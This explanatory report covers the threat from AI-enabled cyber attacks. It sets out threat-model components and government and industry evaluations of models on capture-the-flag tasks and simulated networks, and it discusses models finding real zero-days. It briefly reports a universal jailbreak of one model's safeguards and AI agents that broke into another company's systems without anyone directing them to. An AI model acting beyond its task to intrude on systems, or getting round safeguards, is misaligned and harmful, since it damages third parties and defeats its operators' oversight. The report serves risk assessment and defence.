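# AI-enabled cyber attacks: what is agreed and what is disputed about the threat

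## What a threat model for AI-enabled cyber attacks contains

A cyber attack is an attempt to get into a computer system, network or device without permission, usually to steal or destroy information or to stop an organisation from working. In an AI-enabled cyber attack, an AI model does some or all of the work. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with advice from experts representing more than 30 countries and international organisations, found strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups already use AI in their operations. The report could not establish whether AI had made attacks more numerous or more severe overall.

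Much of the argument about the danger depends on assumptions about who would use an AI model to attack, whom they would attack, and what would follow. A threat model states those assumptions. Security engineers used threat models long before AI could write software. The glossary entry *threat modeling* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines the practice as a form of risk assessment that covers both "the attack and defense sides" of a system, so a list of things an attacker could do is not a complete threat model. For AI-enabled attacks, a usable threat model has six parts: the actor, the actor's access to AI, what the AI can do, the target, the defence and the harm.

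### Flaws, fixes and the stages of an intrusion

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw. Finding a vulnerability and building an exploit for it are separate steps, and many known vulnerabilities have no reliable exploit. Once the software's maker learns of a vulnerability, it can issue a patch, which is an update that removes the flaw. A patch protects only the machines that have it installed. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch yet, usually because the maker does not know about it.

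Exploiting a flaw is one step in an intrusion. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses the kill chain, a standard list of seven stages from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares tools (weaponisation), gets them to the target (delivery), makes use of a flaw (exploitation), establishes a lasting presence (installation), directs the compromised machines from outside (command and control), and finally does what the attack was for, such as stealing files (actions on objectives). An attacker who fails at any necessary stage fails altogether, so defenders have several chances to stop an attack, and skill at one stage is a poor predictor of whether the whole attack will succeed.

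### The six parts

The actors in a threat model can range from novices to advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-funded groups that often work for states. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the capability levels at which those companies promise extra precautions. Most of the companies worry about AI making low-skilled people more capable. Amazon's threshold concerns a "moderately skilled actor" with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive work. Few of the companies' documents deal with expert groups, which the Forum notes may be able to do the most harm.

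An actor's access to AI depends on how the developer has released the model. Many people use models as a service running on the developer's computers, where the developer can apply safeguards: training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering requests and answers, and restricting who may have an account. Some developers also reserve certain capabilities for vetted organisations. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, which are the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. The developer cannot then withdraw the model or enforce safeguards on it. Bengio and colleagues note that an attacker can run such a model offline, where nobody else sees the requests. A threat model therefore differs depending on whether it assumes a closed service with working filters or a downloaded copy.

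The threat model then describes what the AI can do, and especially whether it removes an obstacle for the attacker. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger is AI making it much easier to carry out stages of an attack that used to demand time, money or rare expertise. Finding a zero-day, for instance, can take an expert months. Attacks hardly change if a model does in a minute something that was already easy.

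Targets and defences are easy to confuse, but two otherwise identical clinics can have very different defences. Meta's threshold is unusually exact about both. Its lowest level requires a model to compromise a company-sized network from start to finish, without human help, when the network is protected according to best practice, which includes having every patch in place. However, the Frontier Model Forum found little agreement on what counts as best practice. A description of defences should also cover how fast defenders respond. Meta's next level concerns zero-days that a model can find and reliably exploit before defenders find and patch them, so the same discovery may or may not meet the threshold depending on how fast defenders work.

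Finally, harm may mean one disaster or many small losses. Developers looking for worst cases study events such as the Morris Worm of 1988 and the NotPetya attack of 2017, both of which spread between computers on their own. The Forum leaves open how to compare AI that helps one group carry out an attack on that scale with AI that helps thousands of novices do modest damage. Many company thresholds also refer to "significant" help, and the Forum concedes that nobody has settled how much help that is.

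### Help, delegation and accident

Public debate often merges three situations that need separate threat models. One is uplift, in which a person carries out the attack with help from AI. Uplift is measured by how much more successful the attacker is than the same person would be with other tools. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, where AI lets someone do what they previously could not, from throughput uplift, where AI lets someone do the same thing faster and against more targets. A criminal gang that could already break into small firms gains no capability uplift from an AI assistant, but may gain a lot of throughput uplift.

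Autonomy is the degree to which the AI carries out the attack without human direction. In a fully autonomous attack, a person names a target and the system does everything else. The Frontier Model Forum's members treat this as a major change in itself because human operators get tired, cost money and can attend to only a few targets at once, whereas copies of a software agent (an AI system that plans and takes actions through other programs) can work in parallel without rest. Real cases are partly autonomous. Bengio and colleagues describe an intrusion, disclosed by an AI developer in November 2025, in which the attacker automated 80–90% of the effort and people intervened only at critical decisions. As of February 2026, they knew of no real attack that an AI system had conducted from start to finish.

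In an unintended attack, an AI agent breaks into a system although no person wanted it to. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* reports that OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that capable agents can get into other organisations' systems without human direction, and that an independent assessment estimated that about 700 agents took part. A threat model for this kind of attack has no criminal or spy to list as the actor. Bengio and colleagues define a cyber attack as a malicious attempt to gain access, which fits such an event poorly, and their report treats malicious use and malfunction as separate categories of risk.

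The distinction determines which precautions can work. Refusing suspicious requests and closing accounts may hinder a person who seeks help with an attack, but these measures do nothing about an agent whose operator gave it a legitimate task. Protection against that agent has to come from its training, limits on what it can reach and people monitoring what it does. Evidence about one threat also does not easily apply to the other. An agent's escape from a test does not show how much a novice would gain from using it, nor can an experiment with novices show how an agent behaves when left alone.

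### One server, two estimates

A hypothetical hospital's imaging department depends on an old server. The maker of its software issued a patch three months ago, but the hospital has not installed it because the scanners would be out of use while engineers checked that everything still worked. In this example, a widely available AI model can turn the published vulnerability into a working exploit in an hour, while a skilled person needs two weeks. The hospital's insurer and its head of IT both accept this.

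The insurer thinks the need for two weeks of skilled work kept most criminals away. It expects many more to try now that this obstacle is gone, and says a successful attack would close the department for weeks. The head of IT answers that gangs who target hospitals could already buy or copy an exploit for a flaw this old. The head of IT also says that outsiders cannot reach the server directly and that the backups would get it running again within a day.

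Invented figures illustrate how much their estimates differ as a result. The expected yearly loss is the chance that someone attempts an attack, times the chance that the attempt succeeds, times the cost of a successful attack. The insurer believes AI raises the chance of an attempt from 10% to 40%, with a 50% chance of success and a cost of £4 million, so the expected loss rises from £200,000 to £800,000. The head of IT keeps the chance of an attempt at 10%, believes AI raises the chance of success from 20% to 25%, and puts the cost at £400,000, so the expected loss rises from £8,000 to £10,000. The increase caused by AI, which risk analysts call the marginal risk, is 300 times larger in the insurer's estimate, even though the two disagree only about actors, defences and harm, and not about the AI model.

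Risk analysis covers what could go wrong, how often it will happen and how bad it will be. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that testing a model's abilities covers only the first of these and part of the second. Whether attackers adopt a tool also depends on cost, scale, ease of use and whether the tool helps them avoid detection. The paper's example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords and other secrets. Language models could write such messages by 2023, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing that year. Another monitoring group saw phishing fall sharply after a provider of free web addresses shut down, which suggests that writing the messages had never been the main constraint.

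That evidence is now out of date. A year later, Bengio and colleagues cited a sharp increase in phishing and similar deception during 2024 and judged it very likely that AI had contributed. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had allowed that slow adoption might explain the earlier evidence, and it now seems to explain much of it. A threat model should therefore state when its assumptions about what attackers will bother to do were made.

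### Who is arguing

Four groups are involved in the dispute. Safety researchers study what advanced AI might do, including things that have not happened yet, and tend to start from what models can do and the worst harm that could plausibly result. Security practitioners defend networks, hunt for flaws or respond to break-ins, and tend to ask what attackers could already do and why flaws remain unpatched. Advocates of rapid deployment argue that defenders need wide access to capable models soon. Governments test models, advise the public and sometimes restrict access. The most relevant government bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which test advanced models, and the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helps organisations deal with attacks and publishes forecasts of them.

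Members of these four groups do not always take the positions expected of them. In June 2026, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter opposing the US government's restriction of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which they said would hurt defenders. The government had usually favoured fast deployment, and a call from the head of Amazon, itself an AI developer, had reportedly helped prompt the restriction. Two months later, OpenAI published *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter that many technology and security firms supported. Its signatories predicted, as safety researchers might, that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months, and they asked for more defenders to get capable AI. OpenAI sells such AI, which is a reason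 to examine the proposal closely but does not show that it is wrong. All four groups can also accept one of the letter's premises, that hospitals and water utilities run old, unpatched systems and lack the staff to fix them.

### Which evidence bears on which part

No single kind of evidence covers a whole threat model.

| Part | Evidence that bears on it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Records of real attacks; developers' reports of misuse | Investigators can rarely tell how much AI contributed |
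| Access to AI | Comparisons of open-weight and closed models; attempts to get round safeguards | Results date quickly as new models appear |
| What the AI can do | Set tests; simulated networks; flaws found in real software; experiments with people | Test conditions differ from real attacks |
| Target | Surveys of exposed and outdated systems; incident records | Organisations do not always know what they run |
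| Defence | Patching times; tests against active defenders | Many simulated networks contain no defenders |
| Harm | Losses from past attacks; forecasts and numerical risk models | The worst cases are rare, so estimates lean on judgement |

Evidence on capability is the most plentiful and the easiest to overinterpret. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve hidden text. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses such exercises to gauge uplift and longer simulated attacks to gauge autonomy. The longer simulations suit their purpose, but an exercise that a model completes by itself measures only the model's skill. Uplift is a gain in a person's success, so only a comparison of people working with and without AI measures it directly. For unintended attacks, the relevant evidence is what agents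 did when nobody had asked them to attack, and tests of whether their operators could notice and stop them.

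## Government tests on set tasks and simulated networks

Much of the public evidence about what AI models can do without help comes from AISI, which has tested them on cyber attack tasks since 2023. In some tests, a model works through a suite of short, separate tasks. In others, it has to plan and carry out a long attack on a cyber range, a simulated computer network. Nobody assists the model in either kind of test, so the results concern autonomy rather than uplift. AISI normally tests with the developer's safeguards switched off to find the most a model can do, as it explained after its test agents acted against an outside platform.

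### Short tasks in four tiers

The short tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, which AISI sorts by how much experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the 70 tasks that AISI uses to compare models over time, and puts the best downloadable models four to seven months behind the closed ones. Eighteen of the tasks are "technical non-expert" tasks, which a data analyst with little knowledge of security might solve. Another 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and eight require an expert with more than ten.

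Models were completing apprentice tasks in 2023, and AISI recorded the first successes at expert level in 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, solved expert tasks 73% of the time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI later gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 71.4% on expert tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview's score differed by more than four points between the two reports, so the three-point gap between it and GPT-5.5 means little. The gaps of 16 points or more between these two models and the other two are less likely to be due to chance.

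### The time horizon and how fast it grows

A percentage score depends on which tasks are in the suite, and it becomes uninformative once models get nearly everything right. AISI therefore also reports a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 80%. AISI measures task length by how long a human expert would take.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* sets out the method. AISI gives each task a human completion time, based on timing experts for over a third of the tasks and on experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs each model on the tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per task. It estimates how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the rate is 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, that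 length was 16 minutes. This is how long the tasks would take people, not how long the model worked, and it holds only for tasks similar to those in the suite.

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady pace, it follows the formula

h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/d)

where h0 is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then and d is the doubling time. In November 2025 AISI put d at 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). Starting from 16 minutes, the two estimates give quite different horizons a year later:

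- at d = 8 months, 16 × 2^(12/8) ≈ 45 minutes
- at d = 4.7 months, 16 × 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 94 minutes

After two years, the two results would be about two hours and about nine hours. AISI warns that its curve describes past results and is neither a prediction nor a law, so these calculations show only how sensitive the result is to d.

AISI's estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it left out each model in turn. Two other groups got similar numbers from different tasks. Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for general software work, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten security professionals, found 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus also estimated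 that two leading models of early 2026 could complete tasks of about three hours with 50% success. AISI's 16-minute horizon requires a higher success rate, so the two horizons should not be compared directly, although the growth rates are easier to compare.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's trends. The longest task in AISI's suite would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt within the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. A horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80%, and a model that does not fail at the longest tasks shows no such drop. AISI therefore could not reliably tell how far above the trends the two models were, or whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

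The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of cyber tests into one index. Its *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The index includes AISI's tasks and ranges, so it is only partly a separate check. Epoch AI also responded to sceptics who had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many tests and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. It noted that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, where a real difference would hardly show.

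### The budget matters as much as the model

The limit of 2.5 million tokens keeps results comparable over the years, but it makes models look weaker than they are. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI raised the limit to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and models solved about 8% of the tasks only after passing 10 million tokens. An average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, which any criminal with access to the model could afford.

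Larger token budgets also lengthen the horizon and make progress look faster. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the horizon of the leading models rises from roughly 2 hours of expert work with 2.5 million tokens to roughly 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because no task in the suite is that long. For models released over the previous year, the growth trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third if growth is exponential.

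Across AISI's and METR's tasks, the number of tokens a model needed rose nearly in proportion to the time a person would need. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and AISI expects a week's work to take billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and an observer may mistake a model that ran out of tokens for one that lacked the skill. Newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones do, so this error grows with each generation.

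Some sources of error could also make the estimated horizon too high. AISI has few human timings for the six longest tasks, and other experts might have finished them faster. Six tasks are also a small sample, and the models might have failed other long tasks. Progress is uneven, with newer models doing worse than their predecessors on between 10% and 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. The direction of change is clear despite all these problems, but the precise horizon of any leading model is not. A doubling time also means little without the token budget used to measure it.

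### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Short tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many machines. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, gave this as part of the reason for the institute's move towards ranges. Ghanem described set tasks as unrealistic, too simple for advanced systems, and poor at representing the monitoring that defenders do. AISI's first two ranges were more realistic and complex but did not include monitoring.

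The range called The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from studying the network to taking it over. The other range, Cooling Tower, has seven steps and simulates an industrial control system, the kind of computer system that runs physical machinery. In both, the model starts with access to the network, so neither tests whether it could break in.

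*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and took Opus 4.6 to an average of about 16 steps. An attacker needs no technical knowledge to buy that improvement. The best single attempt reached step 22, but an expert would need only about 6 hours for those 22 steps and 14 for the whole attack. (AISI's later posts put the total at 20 hours.) On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and none got past the third.

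Two months later, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all ten. It did not finish Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test did not show how it would have handled the industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish The Last Ones, in 2 of 10 attempts according to AISI's first report on it and 3 of 10 according to the next. By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to finish Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. People who watch only for new product names may miss improvements like this between versions of the same model.

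With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to about 65%, so these counts cannot rank Mythos Preview's first version against GPT-5.5. They do establish that a complete attack on this network had become possible, which no model could carry out in February.

The sceptical commentator Rob Bowley thought the Mythos Preview result unimpressive because the model was unreliable and expensive. In *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley estimated that one success would take three or four attempts and cost $2,900 to $3,500, while an expert would reliably do the same work for $1,750 to $2,625. The estimate for the model looks too high, because it implies around $900 an attempt, and AISI later put the cost of a 100-million-token attempt by Opus 4.6 at about $85. An attempt by Mythos Preview would have to cost more than six times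 that before an expert at Bowley's lowest price would be cheaper.

The complaint about reliability is stronger, but how much it matters depends on the defence. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and attempts are independent, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7^5). An attacker can keep trying if nobody is monitoring the network. In a monitored network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, who then change passwords, disconnect machines and look for the intruder. Later attempts are then no longer independent of the first.

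The Last Ones had no such defenders. The network was small and deliberately vulnerable, it lacked ordinary defensive tools, and models were not penalised for actions that would trigger alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once given access to the network, but that the test could not establish whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI added that the best models would soon do too well on simulated networks without defences for the results to distinguish between them.

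### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the NCSC. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. The network follows many standard defensive practices and runs automated protection on its machines. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no weak route planted for models to find, so a model could succeed only by finding a weakness that the designers did not know they had left.

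AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models solved the range in every run that finished. One run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated fault in the test equipment. The times and costs in the table come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
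|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Headlines favoured that figure, though it was the best of twelve runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months that people spent building the range, which is a different task from attacking it.

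Even the median figures are a large change from the spring. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts. A model with a true success rate of 75% would do that only about 3% of the time, so Astra's true rate on this range is very probably higher. Its median cost is roughly what Bowley's expert would charge for one hour. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026, failed every time, although AISI says more time, more tokens or different instructions might have helped. According to AISI, the successful models went beyond applying known methods by forming hypotheses about the network and testing them, which it had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for a lot longer.

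The result also contributed to OpenAI's own rating of the danger. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold if, without human help, it can either find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish on hardened targets, given only a general goal. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models meet the threshold. The results are relevant only to the second criterion, and they support the judgement to the extent that Zero Energy counts as a hardened target.

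Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists reasons for caution about that result. No person or AI system was watching for intrusions and responding to them. AISI had turned off one built-in Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. The machines had none of the software updates issued since September. Reaching the narrow goal showed control of the research part of the network but involved no theft or damage. The network had no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment that real companies accumulate. A small, tidy network offers an attacker fewer openings but takes less time to search.

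A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no passwords or accounts, but AISI says they in effect started with an intruder's foothold. Zero Energy was meant to test an attack from outside, but it mostly measured what a model can do after somebody has got in. The result is still relevant to real attacks, because criminals and spies can get a first foothold in other ways, such as with stolen passwords. The Last Ones had also assumed a foothold from the start. But no AISI range has yet shown a model breaking into a hardened network from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

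Because of the foothold and the missing updates, the result also seems to fall short of Meta's lowest cyber threshold, which requires a complete attack on a fully patched network. A result can therefore support one developer's top rating without meeting another's definition of a serious capability.

Safeguards limit who can use a model's cyber abilities but don't remove those abilities. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled, and OpenAI released the model with tighter controls and extra vetting for people who want broader access. How much protection these controls give depends on how hard they are to bypass. AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a way round the safeguards that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether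 the final version worked.

The lack of internet access, which AISI had normally allowed in earlier cyber tests, also held the models back. Better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could each have improved the results, which AISI describes as "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

### Comparable tests elsewhere

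Shanghai AI Laboratory measures autonomy with a similar set of tests called PACEbench. In February 2026 Liu and colleagues expanded it to 32 simulated environments across four kinds of scenario, including 17 new and more complex ones. PACEbench's many environments make it better suited to showing whether a skill carries over from one setting to another, while AISI's few large ranges better show whether a model can keep working for many hours.

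Liu and colleagues tested 13 Chinese and American models on CyBench, a separate public collection of set tasks. The models solved easy and medium-difficulty tasks quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning. They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at recovering from their mistakes. By June, Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview had essentially exhausted CyBench. Models released up to January 2026 did have the weakness that Liu and colleagues found, but that finding can't be used to judge the best models at the end of the year. The Astra models, for example, succeeded on Zero Energy by working through failed experiments for hours.

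The more recent *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports tests in which the model had to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the top tier. On Irregular's simulated end-to-end attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. So although GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, it still fails often on other tests. Its perfect score shows that Zero Energy was too easy for this model, but not how many other networks would be too easy as well.

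### What the results imply about defended networks

Safety researchers have good reason to take these results as a warning. In February 2026 no model could finish an attack on a small, deliberately weak network. By November one model was succeeding every time on a network that experts had tried to secure. AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year and sees no sign of a slowdown. Within eight months, the Zero Energy result answered most of the reasonable objection to the April result, that the network was too weak and its builders had planted the way in. On this view, relying heavily on the remaining objections would be imprudent, because attackers will have the next models too. Many real organisations also look more like The Last Ones than like Zero Energy, and attackers can choose which ones to target.

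A security practitioner can accept every number above and still regard the tests as weak evidence about defended systems. Much of modern defence consists of noticing an intruder and reacting, and AISI has published no range result in which anyone did that. If an attack takes 15 hours, defenders have that long to catch it. In March 2026 the NCSC observed that attack activity by the models of that time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduces an openly available set of ranges, reached a similar view in June. It found that AI systems were "far from reliable end-to-end attackers", that their results varied widely between runs, and that they left warning signs when the simulated network had defences.

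Those observations are older than the Astra models. Noisy behaviour in AISI's ranges also does not show how quiet a model could be if told to stay hidden, because setting off alarms there had no consequences. *AgentCyberRange* is better evidence on this point because its systems did face defences.

Human defenders are not dependable either. In an exercise, specialists from CISA, the US agency responsible for the security of critical infrastructure, attacked two critical infrastructure organisations. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that they gained deep control of both networks, and that only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. Two organisations are far too few to estimate how often defenders miss an attack, but the exercise shows that having a security team does not guarantee catching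 an intruder. The practitioner's argument applies only to organisations that can catch one.

Both readers can therefore agree that the best models, given a foothold and run without safeguards, can now take over a small network that has reasonable technical protection but nobody watching it. The results are a direct warning to organisations with such networks, and the NCSC told organisations in December to reassess their resilience. The remaining disagreement is about well-monitored networks, where the outcome depends on whether a model can reach its goal before people notice it and shut it out. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, and a result from one of those would be much more direct evidence on this question than another perfect score on Zero Energy.

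## Flaws that models found in real software

AISI built its simulated networks for testing and chose how hard to make them, but nobody knows in advance which flaws are in software that people already use. A model that finds a zero-day cannot simply be recalling an answer from its training data. Anthropic gave this as a reason for testing Mythos Preview on real software, after the model had scored close to the maximum on most of the company's set tests.

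### What Anthropic reported in April 2026

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published the day Anthropic announced the model, reported that the model had found thousands of flaws of apparently high or critical severity, the top two of the four usual levels. The model could also find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the widely used video-processing library FFmpeg, was 16 years old, although researchers had tested the library heavily with automated tools.

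People and earlier tools had missed these flaws for years, but old flaws are not necessarily severe. The OpenBSD flaw would let an attacker crash machines but not take them over. Anthropic did not consider the FFmpeg flaw critical and thought it would be hard to exploit.

The search needed little human skill. After a short, general request to find a vulnerability, copies of the model worked on different parts of a program's source code, almost always without further help. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the total is the fairer figure.

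Anthropic separately tested whether its models could build exploits. The test used flaws that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found in the part of the Firefox browser that runs websites' code. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had since patched them. Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. That figure counts successful attempts, not different flaws, and the exploits worked against one component rather than the whole browser. Mythos Preview also sometimes failed to build a working exploit, as with a flaw it found in software that cloud companies use to keep their customers apart.

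Carlini and colleagues also reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to work overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning. This is anecdotal evidence of uplift, because nobody compared these engineers with similar people using other tools.

Anthropic checked the findings in several ways. Most of the flaws it described were errors in how a program uses memory, which an automatic tool can reliably confirm. Another copy of the model reviewed each report to weed out trivial problems. Professional reviewers then examined 198 reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and a rating within one level of it in 98%. Anthropic extrapolated its claim of thousands of serious flaws from that sample.

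The people who maintain the software had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details of the rest to avoid helping attackers. It instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the withheld reports, so that outsiders could later confirm that it had them in April. A fingerprint cannot show that a flaw is real or serious, so readers had to take most of the results on trust for the time being.

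### The count since April

Anthropic has since published running totals for open-source software, whose code anyone can read. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave the number of candidate flaws, and Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the number that Anthropic had reported and the number that maintainers had patched. The latest figures, from the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated in November, include flaws that other Claude models found.

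| Open-source software, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates and judged 6,009, or 94.2%, to be real. Anthropic counts a finding as real even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. The firms prioritize the findings that look most serious, so the rate may not hold for the tens of thousands they have not reviewed. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without this outside check.

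The April figures on severity have held up less well. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but that only 62.4% were high or critical. Maintainers were stricter still. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared findings that both the model and a maintainer had rated, and found that the model put 91.5% in the top two severity levels while maintainers put 51.3% there. The close agreement on the first 198 reports did not continue, although many flaws are serious even by the stricter ratings.

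The number of patches is also disputed. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put the number of fixes at 217, using a detailed ledger that Anthropic publishes beside the dashboard, and said this looked like "a staggering failure". The ledger is probably out of date, because Garrity had separately traced 442 CVE records (public identifiers for confirmed vulnerabilities) to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. The mismatch is still a good reason not to trust the exact totals. On either count, maintainers had patched fewer than one in eight of the reported flaws.

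A much larger figure comes from Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to the model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the project uncovered at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic said that more than 33,000 of its verified flaws, including some from its open-source scans, had so far received a high or critical rating. It based this on a survey of only some partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders can check the open-source findings as details come out, but have no comparable way to check flaws in the partners' own software.

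### The sceptics' case

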